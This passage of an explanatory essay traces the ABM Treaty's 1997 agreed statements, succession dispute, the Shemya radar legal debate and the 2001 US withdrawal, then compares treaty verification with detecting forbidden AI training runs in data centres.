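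The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered slower theatre defences, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster ones.

| | Slower systems | Faster systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | No more than 3 km/s in any part of a test flight | More than 3 km/s |
| Target speed in tests | No more than 5 km/s | No more than 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | No more than 3,500 km | No more than 3,500 km |
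| Result of meeting these limits | The system automatically complies with Article VI(a) | Each country still has to judge whether its own system complies |
| Interceptors based in space | Not covered | Banned |

The figure of 3 kilometres per second was a dividing line, though some American critics mistook it for a speed limit. All the numbers referred to performance in tests, which the other side could track. The commission also made it harder to disguise a fast test by counting a missile as an interceptor in all its launches if a country had fired it at a ballistic target even once.

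Under the rule for slower systems, THAAD would have complied automatically, because its interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second and the Pentagon planned to test it only against targets within the limits. Even a test against a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, more than twice that of the SS-N-5, would have complied.

The Navy's Theater Wide system was a harder case because its interceptor would fly at just under 4.5 kilometres per second. Its planned tests also stayed within the target limits, but that did not automatically make the system legal. The United States still had to decide whether the system had a forbidden capability, and its own review concluded that the planned tests would not violate the treaty.

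Some Russian observers argued that Washington needed Moscow's agreement before deploying such a system. The text gives this argument little support, since it requires the parties only to "hold consultations and discuss" their concerns. But its preamble says that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. The same interceptor might pose no such threat if deployed on two ships but a considerable one if deployed on forty. The United States had refused limits on numbers and locations, so the agreement provided no way to determine how many ships would pose a realistic threat.

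Critics attacked this compromise from opposite sides. Some arms control advocates said that "realistic threat" was a weaker test than Article VI, which forbade giving even one theatre interceptor the capability to stop one strategic missile. Opponents of the ABM Treaty feared that the Pentagon would weaken its systems to avoid long arguments with Russia. To ease Russian concerns, the parties had agreed to exchange information every year about their theatre defences, including the interceptors' highest demonstrated speeds and the number of launchers on each type of ship. This information would have helped Russia estimate a threat, but it would not have settled what counted as "realistic".

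### Who inherited the treaty?

The Soviet Union's dissolution in late 1991 left the ABM Treaty without one of its two parties, and many former Soviet installations now lay outside Russia. Ukraine had two early-warning radars, and Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan had one each. The test range at Sary Shagan was in Kazakhstan, and Russia was building a new radar in Belarus. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, these radars would no longer have stood on the periphery of its territory, and Article IX would have forbidden it to transfer ABM equipment to its neighbours.

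The five governments dealt with this in a *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed the same day as the agreed statements and published online by the Federation of American Scientists. It named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Together they would be allowed one ABM site and fifteen test launchers, and the treaty's term "periphery" would mean the outer edge of their combined territory. Russia could keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries consented.

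Opponents in Washington argued that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Flouting the Constitution*, Schaefer and Johnson (1998) objected that the 1997 agreements would "regenerate" a treaty with the "now-defunct Soviet Union" and that the administration was already carrying them out without the Senate's consent. If the treaty had lapsed, the United States was free to build a national missile defence, and reviving the treaty would require a new Senate vote.

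The administration replied, in a fact sheet on FAS's website (1997), that the treaty "continues in force" and that the governments only needed to settle which new states would assume the Soviet Union's rights and obligations. Its lawyers argued that presidents had often settled such questions by executive agreement, without treating them as amendments. The United States had also preserved the INF and START treaties by arranging for former Soviet republics to take part.

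The administration had the better argument about whether the treaty survived the Soviet Union's breakup. The former republics, except the Baltic states, had agreed in 1992 to assume Soviet treaty obligations jointly, and Washington and Moscow went on treating the ABM Treaty as binding. Even George W. Bush's administration, which wanted to be rid of the treaty, gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 2001, a step it would not have needed if the treaty had already lapsed. Kellerhals reports in *U.S. Will Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the administration notified all four states named in the memorandum.

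The Senate had a stronger case for voting on the memorandum. Clinton's officials said it was not a substantive change, because the successor states could still deploy only one site with 100 interceptors. But it redrew the territory the rules covered, allowed transfers among four countries and gave three more governments a say in future amendments. Some opponents imagined the United States being outvoted four to one. John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had not complicated the talks on theatre defences.

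The Senate got its way by attaching a condition to an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe, much as it had used the INF Treaty in 1988. Clinton did not have the votes to remove the condition, so he promised to submit the memorandum. He had already agreed to submit the statements on theatre defences.

### Why the agreements never took effect

The memorandum could enter into force only after all five governments had ratified or approved it, and the agreed statements could enter into force only with it. Clinton planned to send the package to the Senate once the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts in nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Yeltsin sent the 1997 agreements to the Duma in April 1998. The Duma did not approve START II until April 2000.

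By then the Senate was hostile. The Duma had made American ratification of the 1997 agreements a condition for START II, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Controversies Abound in Wake of Clinton Visit to Europe* (2000). But Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had said he would not consider any arms control agreement with Russia while Clinton was president. The Senate never approved the 1997 agreements, so they never took effect.

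The main obstacle was disagreement over whether to preserve the treaty, not the numbers themselves. In a defence bill for 1996, Congress had already used a target speed of 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres to define an ABM test. But many Republicans objected to anything that would prolong the treaty, because they wanted a national missile defence. The Russian government wanted the agreements in order to preserve the treaty, and better technical definitions could not reconcile those aims.

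### The failed attempt to permit a national defence

In 1999 Clinton signed a law making it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. The administration planned to begin with 100 interceptors in Alaska and a precise new radar on Shemya, the Alaskan island where the older Cobra Dane radar stood. The system was meant to protect all fifty states from a small attack, for example by North Korea, but Article I of the treaty banned nationwide defence.

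American and Russian officials began discussing amendments in August 1999. The Arms Control Association's *How a Limited National Missile Defense Would Impact the ABM Treaty* reports that Washington asked only for the changes needed for the first stage and said it would ask for more later. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke of "adjusting it slightly". A Russian general, Valery Manilov, compared the proposal to keeping a house after removing its foundation.

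Manilov's comparison was more accurate, because the 1997 agreements had kept the ban on nationwide defence, whereas this amendment would have permitted such a defence and led to further requests. Russia refused again when Clinton met President Vladimir Putin that June (Boese 2000, *Little Progress on ABM, START at Moscow Summit*).

### When would the Shemya radar break the treaty?

The Pentagon wanted the system ready by 2005, so it had to start building the Shemya radar in spring 2001. If starting work broke the treaty, the United States would have to give six months' notice of withdrawal before Clinton left office in January 2001. In June 2000 the press reported that government lawyers had given Clinton other options.

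The lawyers identified three stages at which a violation might begin, according to a New York Times report relayed in CBS News' *Split Over Missile Shield Plan*.

| Stage that would break the treaty | Expected date | Latest time to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring the first concrete | May 2001 | About the end of 2000 |
| Completing the concrete foundation | Late 2001 or 2002 | Mid-2001 or later |
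| Laying the rails that would carry the radar | 2002 | Between mid-2001 and mid-2002 |

Only the strictest option would have forced Clinton to decide on withdrawal. William Cohen, the secretary of defence, favoured the option based on the rails, but senior State Department officials disagreed. *Defense Secretary Cohen on Upcoming Missile Defense Decision* (2000), an American Institute of Physics report on his Senate testimony, quotes him predicting that the Russians would claim a violation "the minute you cut down a tree".

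All three options were looser than the earlier American position. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that the Reagan administration had told the Soviet Union that any work on a forbidden system violated the treaty. AFP (2000) describes this understanding as part of the treaty, but the treaty's articles do not specify when construction begins. Article II says only that ABM components include those "under construction".

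Cohen's position would have made some sense if the building's purpose were secret, because a concrete slab can support many kinds of building, while rails made for a radar show what is being built. But the United States had announced what it was going to build on Shemya, and in ordinary language a building is under construction once workers are pouring its foundation. American officials had also treated a mere pedestal at Gomel as the start of deployment. The new advice would have excused the earliest work at Krasnoyarsk, but not the half-built radar, which would have broken the treaty on any of the three readings.

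When asked how the administration had obtained such convenient advice, an unnamed Pentagon official credited "better lawyers." The advice resembled the broad interpretation of 1985. In both cases, American lawyers read the treaty as permitting more when a weapons programme needed it, without Moscow's agreement and contrary to what Washington had said before.

But the lawyers in 2000 claimed much less than the broad interpretation, which would have permanently freed a whole class of weapons from the limits on testing. Nobody argued that the finished Shemya radar would be legal without an amendment, and the new readings would have postponed the violation by less than two years. Russian satellites could not have measured everything that mattered about a laser in orbit, but they could have watched each stage of the radar's construction. Russia would therefore have lost some formal notice but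 still known that the radar was being built.

The Clinton administration also handled the legal advice differently from the Reagan administration. McFarlane had announced the broad interpretation on television before the legal work was complete. The Department of Defense's spokesman said in the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) that the lawyers had prepared several options and that Clinton had not chosen among them.

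On 1 September 2000, Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor because he had concluded that waiting would not significantly delay the system, according to an official summary published with the White House's *Remarks by the President on National Missile Defense* (2000). The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Opts for Sea-Based Missile Defense Radar* reports that, after the treaty ended, the Pentagon decided to put the new radar on a platform at sea. Article V would also have banned a sea-based radar.

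## Why did the United States withdraw in 2002, and did the disputes cause it?

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty that December. The two compliance disputes of the 1980s had little to do with his decision. Both had ended by 1993, and his government gave neither as a reason. Bush and his senior officials wanted more kinds of missile defence than the treaty allowed, and they took office when Russia could do little to penalise the United States for leaving. New missile threats made their case more persuasive, but the Clinton administration had seen the same threats and tried to amend the treaty instead.

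### A missile over Japan

In July 1998 a commission set up by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence, concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, perhaps with little warning. On 31 August North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 rocket over Japan, with a third stage that American analysts had not known about. Paul Wolfowitz, Bush's deputy secretary of defence, testified in July 2001 that the intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea could now deliver a small payload to the United States (International Information Programs, *Wolfowitz Says U.S. Will Move Beyond ABM Treaty*, 2001).

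The launch changed the debate in Congress, even though a small payload is much lighter than a nuclear warhead. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the bill that made a national missile defence American policy. By the time Bush took office, few senators opposed such a defence in principle, but senators disagreed about whether to keep the treaty while building it.

### A year of talks with Russia

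The Bush administration wanted to leave the treaty from the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn't Stand Still*. On 1 May 2001, Bush called in a speech for a wide range of missile defences. Rusten (2010) judges in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* that this priority would very likely mean withdrawal. But Bush wanted Russia's consent, and his officials spent the rest of the year seeking it.

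Bush first met President Vladimir Putin in Slovenia on 16 June. Putin asked what the treaty prevented the United States from doing, and suggested that specialists study the question. Bush replied that it prevented the United States from intercepting missiles just after launch, but his main objection was political. According to the White House record, he said the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". Putin said the United States was using North Korea's missiles as an "excuse" to abrogate the treaty. Neither man is recorded as mentioning Krasnoyarsk or the old arguments about testing.

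In July they agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. American officials presented this as progress, but Putin told his cabinet the next day that there had been no real breakthrough and that Russia still adhered to the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

On 24 July 2001, John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the treaty severely limited the testing needed for effective defences and no longer suited relations between countries that were not enemies (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Administration's Missile Defense Program and the ABM Treaty*, 2001). He rejected the line-by-line amendments that Clinton had sought because the treaty was "fundamentally in conflict" with the Bush administration's approach.

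The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001) records that Bush gave Putin two options on 8 November. If Russia let the United States test "freely and without any restrictions", the United States would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". If Putin could not accept that, Bush would withdraw at a later date and start testing six months after giving notice. Putin said he would think about it. He had already told Bush that the treaty should allow "needed flexibility".

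Putin later claimed that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it jointly. *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* (Boese) reports that Rumsfeld, by then secretary of defence, acknowledged that the Americans had spent "the better part of the year" on a mutual withdrawal. The November call shows that Putin's account was incomplete, because Bush had also offered to stay in the treaty for a time. But that offer had little value for Russia, because it would have removed every limit on testing, including those on ordinary interceptors and radars that even the broad interpretation had left in place. Only the limits on deployment would have remained, for a period that Bush did not specify.

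### Were the planned tests illegal?

The administration's answers about whether its tests would violate the treaty changed within a month. On 13 June Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile-defence programme, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he knew of no planned activity that would violate the treaty in fiscal year 2002. Two weeks later Rumsfeld said he did not know whether that was true. On 12 July Wolfowitz predicted a conflict with the treaty "in months rather than in years". Carl Levin, the committee's Democratic chairman, later complained in an article for the Arms Control Association that the committee never got a clear answer.

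Wolfowitz told the committee that the Pentagon had designed the tests neither to comply with the treaty nor to violate it. A conflict was therefore a predictable result of the administration's own planning. His examples of possible conflicts included a new test site, where construction was due to start in April 2002, and the use of radars on Aegis warships to track long-range missiles. He expected lawyers to disagree about whether the treaty allowed each one.

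On 25 October Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had put off several activities to avoid any chance of violating the treaty. The administration had long warned that its tests would conflict with the treaty, and Rumsfeld said "That has now happened", according to Kellerhals (2001) in *Several Ballistic Missile Defense Tests Halted, Rumsfeld Says*. Aegis radars were to have tracked the target and the interceptor during a test on 24 October, and a rocket launching a satellite on 14 November. Rumsfeld also mentioned a radar at Vandenberg, according to Boese in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty*.

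The planned tests might have violated the treaty. Article V's ban on sea-based components would apply if the Aegis radar counted as an ABM radar. Under the 1978 definition, tracking a missile was not enough to make it one, so the November plan, which involved no interceptor, was probably legal. The October plan was more doubtful, and its legality depended on whether the ship's radar would work together with the ABM radar that guided the interceptor. Rumsfeld called the treaty fairly ambiguous and said only that some people might have seen the tests as violations, according to DVIDS, a military news service.

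A critic at the Carnegie Endowment (2001), a research institute in Washington, noticed that the Pentagon had moved the Aegis role from a test planned for February to one in October. The move created a conflict with the treaty shortly before Putin's visit to Washington in November. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the Pentagon moved the role to create the conflict.

The treaty was not delaying the most advanced part of the US missile defence programme. On 3 December 2001, a ground-based interceptor hit a target representing a long-range missile, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Announces Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, Outlines a 'New Triad'* (2002) reports. The treaty did obstruct defences based at sea, in the air and in space, but these were at an earlier stage. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called losing the treaty "a high price to pay" for tests that the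 programme did not yet need.

### The notice of 13 December 2001

In a diplomatic note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the United States named the "extraordinary events" that Article XV required (State Department, *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty*, 2001). According to the note, various states and "non-state entities" had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and some were prepared to use them against the United States. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

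The note cites no past violation by the Soviet Union or Russia. It mentions that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, but only as background. The sentence that makes the legal claim begins "These events" and directly follows the passage about weapons and missiles. Bush did not mention a violation either when he announced the decision in the White House garden (Bush 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). He said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue" states.

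The omission does not prove that the old disputes were irrelevant. Bush was trying to stay on good terms with Putin, and an accusation about a radar that the Soviet Union had agreed in 1989 to demolish would have served no diplomatic purpose. But Bolton had little reason to be tactful when he listed the treaty's faults for the Senate in July, and he did not mention Soviet cheating either.

Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubted that the threats Bush cited met the standard in Article XV. The growing number of long-range missiles was clearly related to the treaty's subject, but the attacks of 11 September were not, since the hijackers used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. Biden conceded that this would make a "nice legal argument" but was unlikely to stop the president, because Article XV left the judgement to the withdrawing country.

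### Putin's response and a failed lawsuit

Putin called the decision "mistaken" in a statement the same day, which Russia's ambassador circulated at the United Nations (Lavrov (2001), in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He said that it did not threaten Russia and that Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. He confirmed that Russia had refused to withdraw jointly, and asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side's strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200.

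Others in Russia were angrier. In January the Duma voted 326 to 3 for a resolution calling the withdrawal "mistaken and destabilising". Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, asked why other countries should keep their agreements if one country did not. America's allies barely criticised the withdrawal in public, although a European diplomat told Boese that this reflected resignation more than support.

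Opponents in Congress had little effect. Levin had vowed in the spring not to fund activities that would violate the treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Europe and Missiles Changes and Myths* (2001). By January 2002 Congress had approved $7.9 billion for missile defence, only $400 million less than Bush had requested.

On 6 June 2002 Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, offered a resolution saying that Bush should seek Congress's approval before withdrawing. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against his ruling. Five days later Kucinich and other members sued Bush, Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Colin Powell. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone.

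The withdrawal took effect on 13 June, while the case was pending. On 30 December Judge John Bates dismissed the case (*Kucinich v. Bush*). He ruled that the thirty-two plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole rather than on them personally. They had also taken part in the June vote and lost. He also ruled that ending a treaty was a political question, which courts should leave to the president and Congress. For this he relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court had thrown out a similar challenge. He did not decide whether the Constitution allowed Bush to act alone, and the plaintiffs chose not to appeal, as the Arms Control Association reported.

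Reagan's reinterpretation of the treaty met much stronger resistance than Bush's withdrawal from it, even though withdrawal was the more drastic step. Senators in the 1980s could argue that Reagan was breaking a promise made to the Senate in 1972. Senators could not argue this against Bush, because the treaty the Senate had approved explicitly gave the United States the right to leave.

### Did the disputes wear down support?

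The timing suggests that the disputes did not cause the withdrawal. If they had, the pressure to leave should have been greatest while they were unresolved, but in 1988, with the Krasnoyarsk radar still standing, Reagan decided against even declaring a material breach. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, twelve years after the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar and eight years after Clinton gave up the broad interpretation.

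The American complaint had also changed since the 1980s, when officials objected that the Soviet Union was not complying with the treaty. Bolton objected to the treaty's severe limits on missile defences, which its negotiators had intended.

The disputes may still have had an indirect influence. Jesse Helms, the Republican senator who had asked about Soviet radars in 1987, helped to block Clinton's agreements and told the July 2001 hearing that "the treaty does not exist". The Krasnoyarsk radar may have convinced senators like him that the treaty restrained only the United States. But the legal reason Helms gave in 2001 was that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

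The broad interpretation and the withdrawal had a common cause, because supporters of both wanted freedom to build missile defences. In the Heritage Foundation's papers, the preferred legal method changed from a loose reading of the treaty in 1985 to amendment in 1991. By 1995 a Heritage study group was recommending that the United States overturn the treaty, according to the foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*. Reviving the broad interpretation would not have helped Bush much, because the tests he postponed involved radars, not new technologies.

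### Had the treaty lost its purpose?

The official explanation was that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended, and that it left Americans exposed to new enemies. This explanation fits the sequence of events better. The Rumsfeld Commission and the North Korean launch came just before the 1999 law, which had bipartisan support. It also fits the modest scale of the plans. Bolton told senators that the defences would stop "handfuls of missiles, not thousands", which would be useful against North Korea but not Russia.

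The Soviet collapse also made withdrawal less risky. In 1988 one of Reagan's officials worried that the Soviet Union would build defences faster than the United States if the treaty ended, but nobody had much reason to fear that from Russia in 2001.

But Clinton had faced the same North Korean missile and the same weakened Russia, and had chosen to seek amendments and postpone deployment. Levin and Biden pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the United States. The new threats therefore explain why many politicians wanted a limited defence, but not why Bush wanted to leave the treaty. He may have had no alternative, since Russia had already refused Clinton's amendments. The administration never seriously tested Putin's claim in 2001 that he was ready to modify the treaty, because it had ruled out the kind of amendment he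 might have accepted.

Some opponents had also decided against the treaty before the North Korean launch. In a 1992 paper for the Heritage Foundation, Savelyev argued that countries that were no longer enemies should drop Cold War assumptions. Bolton made much the same argument in 2001.

### Did its opponents simply gain power?

If the election of a government hostile to the treaty was the decisive change, that government should have withdrawn soon after taking office, and its officials should have preferred leaving the treaty to amending it. Both things happened. Rumsfeld told a House committee in June 2001 that the treaty "never was the centerpiece or cornerstone of strategic stability" (Porth (2001), in *Rumsfeld Disavows ABM Treaty As Cornerstone of Strategic Stability*). He accepted that it had been of some value during the Cold War, but his claim went further than saying that circumstances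 had changed.

Having opponents of the treaty in office does not fully explain the withdrawal, because opponents had held power before. Reagan wanted a nationwide defence more than any other president, and critics of the treaty filled senior posts under him and the elder Bush, yet neither president withdrew. The administration of 2001 was not united either. Boese describes Powell as probably its least supportive top official, and George W. Bush spent most of a year seeking an agreement with Putin.

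The main difference between Reagan's time and 2001 was that leaving the treaty had become less risky and politically easier. If Reagan had withdrawn, the Soviet Union could have answered with more missiles and its own defences, and Congress would not fully fund SDI. By the time Bush took office, Russia wanted good relations and Congress had endorsed national missile defence by law. The new threats and the Soviet collapse made the consequences of withdrawal acceptable, and the 2000 election put people in office who wanted it. If Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, had won that very close election, he would probably have continued to seek amendments.

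### What followed

Russia's clearest response concerned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Putin had said in December 2001 that Russia would regain the right to such missiles once the ABM Treaty ended. On 14 June 2002, the day after it ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The loss was limited because START II had never entered into force.

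US-Russian relations did not collapse. In May 2002 the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which limited deployed warheads. Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026) places the treaty in a period of close cooperation. Missile defence became a serious quarrel later, when the United States planned to install parts of its system in Poland and the Czech Republic, which Article IX of the ABM Treaty would have banned. In 2007 Bush told Putin that he had not realised how harshly Russia would react, according to transcripts released by the National Security Archive (2025).

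Critics had predicted an arms race. Biden expected China to build a much larger arsenal and predicted a debate within five years about whether Japan should have nuclear weapons. A supporter of the withdrawal wrote in The Washington Times (2012) that "the sky didn't fall", while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Seventeen years post-ABM Treaty withdrawal, where are we?* (2019) concluded that nothing good had come of it. The number of deployed American and Russian warheads fell for years after 2002, which counts against the simplest version of the arms race prediction. China's arsenal did grow greatly, but most of the growth came more than fifteen years after the withdrawal, when China had other reasons for it.

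Whether the withdrawal led Russia to develop new kinds of weapons is harder to settle. In March 2018 Putin presented several, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Evading missile defences is a plausible reason to build such weapons. But work on the glider began in the Soviet period, while the ABM Treaty was in force, and Putin had an interest in blaming Washington. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favours missile defence, rejects the idea that defences drive arms races. It quotes a senior Soviet officer who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union to keep more offensive weapons than it would have had without it. His remark does not show what Russia would have built after 2002 if the treaty had survived.

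The United States put its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and later had 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit and a mission that includes defending against attacks by major powers. Bolton had assured senators in 2001 that the planned defences could not cancel out Russia's deterrent. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic offensive forces, has also ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

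## How could an AI agreement judge a data centre of unclear purpose?

An agreement that limited the training of very large AI models would raise the question of what a data centre is for, much as the ABM Treaty did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Many data centres can do both training, the computation that creates a model, and inference, the computation that runs the finished model for its users.

A data centre would be harder to judge from outside than the radar was. Satellites could locate a large one and indicate its size, but evidence of how its owner used the chips would have to come from inside the site or from equipment attached to it. Most of the technology for collecting that evidence is still experimental.

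### A radar and a data centre compared

| Feature | Krasnoyarsk radar | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility from space | Antenna buildings visible years before completion | Buildings and cooling equipment visible, chips hidden |
| Time to build | About five years still to go when analysts found it | Probably months to a few years |
| What the design reveals | Location, direction and tilt pointed to early warning | Size and power supply indicate capacity, not use |
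| How fast the use can change | Years, because the main parts would need replacing | Possibly within a day, by loading different software |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove that heat. Small sites are easier to miss. The paper describes a data centre recognition program that missed four sites, all with a power capacity below 10 megawatts.

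*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a large gap between locating a data centre and determining how its owner uses it. The Krasnoyarsk radar's fixed antenna showed its purpose, but a data centre's use depends largely on its software. The airborne telescope of the 1980s posed a similar problem, because the Soviet Union could not examine its computers from outside.

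The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty while it was still under construction, so the United States had years to object before the radar could operate. Under a limit on training, building the data centre would be legal, and the violation would begin only when the owner started a forbidden training run. Other governments would have to detect and stop the run before it finished.

### A site declared for inference

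Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its owner has declared that it does only inference. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run would achieve 40 per cent of their full speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so if the owner secretly used the whole site for training for that long, it could supply

100,000 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

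A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. If the agreement banned unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, this site would pass the limit after about 29 days.

Satellites would find the site easily. At the rate given in *How to Catch a GPU*, 100,000 chips of this kind would produce about 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors could compare the cooling equipment with the owner's declared number of chips, but satellite images would not show what the chips were doing.

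**Electricity records** would give inspectors a little more information. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large, fairly steady load that lasts from days to months, whereas demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits. If a site that supposedly served the public drew the same power at four in the morning as at noon, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. This would not prove that the site was training a model, because the owner might serve several time zones or fill quiet hours with other permitted work. Inspectors could also use the records to estimate roughly the most computing a site could have done. A site that used a tenth of the electricity it needed at full load could not have completed the whole 90-day run.

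**A fast power meter** could detect training more directly. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In tests on simulated sites declared for inference, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the operator did not try to hide the training. The meter has to take only about two readings a second.

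With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings from a whole day, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites then set off an alarm. They also tried eight ways of disguising a training run. The most effective escaped detection for a day in 13 per cent of cases, but in small experiments it needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the 100,000-chip site, which nobody has shown, the 90-day run would take about 174 days.

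These results come from a model of a data centre's power use, not from measurements at a real one. The program also identifies training only by its rhythm, and some innocent computing has a similar rhythm. Judging a site would be harder if the agreement allowed it to do small training runs or fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing AI model. Those would produce the same kind of signal, and the program could not measure the size of the run. The ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars caused a similar problem.

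**Chip records** could supply the missing quantity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that produce signed measurements of the computing they did for a training run. But the operator holds the chips, so the records are only as reliable as the chips' protection against tampering. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings from the chips identified training with 98 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads, which were deliberately disguised.

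**Inspectors** could establish how many chips the site held and whether anyone had tampered with the meters. They could also have a trusted computer repeat a sample of the declared work to confirm that the site had done it. This is part of a wider method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did in total and check whether the declared work adds up to it.

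The accounts would have to be fairly precise. If inspectors could not account for 10 per cent of the site's computing, that remainder could supply 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and pass the 10²⁶ limit in about 290 days. Inspectors would also have to keep checking, because they would learn little from a single visit about what the chips did the following week. The Americans who visited Krasnoyarsk in 1987 learned things that would stay true for years, because nobody could quickly rebuild the antenna.

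### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments might refuse inspections this thorough even if they meant to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage. Sometimes deterring cheating would take more monitoring than the inspected country can safely allow, and then no agreement is possible.

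Their mathematical model sets out the first condition. Leaving out the discount it applies to future gains, an agreement deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat loses if found out. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. λ also appears on the left because the model assumes that the other side notices once the effort succeeds.

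Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch only about 11 per cent of attempts if the chance of success is 0.1, but about 71 per cent if it is 0.3. These values are invented, but they show why the speed of conversion matters. A country that starts building a large radar has almost no chance of finishing it within a few months, whereas the owner of an existing data centre could finish a banned training run in that time. Monitoring of data centres would therefore have to be much more reliable than monitoring of radars.

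Better monitoring makes the second condition harder to meet. Someone who can see exactly what runs on an AI chip may also be able to copy the model, learn how the company trained it or read its customers' data. A government might fear that a rival's inspectors would take home the technology the agreement was supposed to limit.

Cold War negotiators found one way round this problem. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled for less intrusive inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. Researchers on AI verification want a similar device that confirms one fact about a computation and discloses little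 else. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make this possible.

The theory also suggests caution in interpreting a refusal to allow inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had. A company that keeps inspectors out of its data centre might likewise be protecting trade secrets rather than hiding a banned training run. An agreement could make refusal itself a violation, an option that Baker and colleagues mention, so that the parties would not have to guess the reason for it.

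### Uses that look alike

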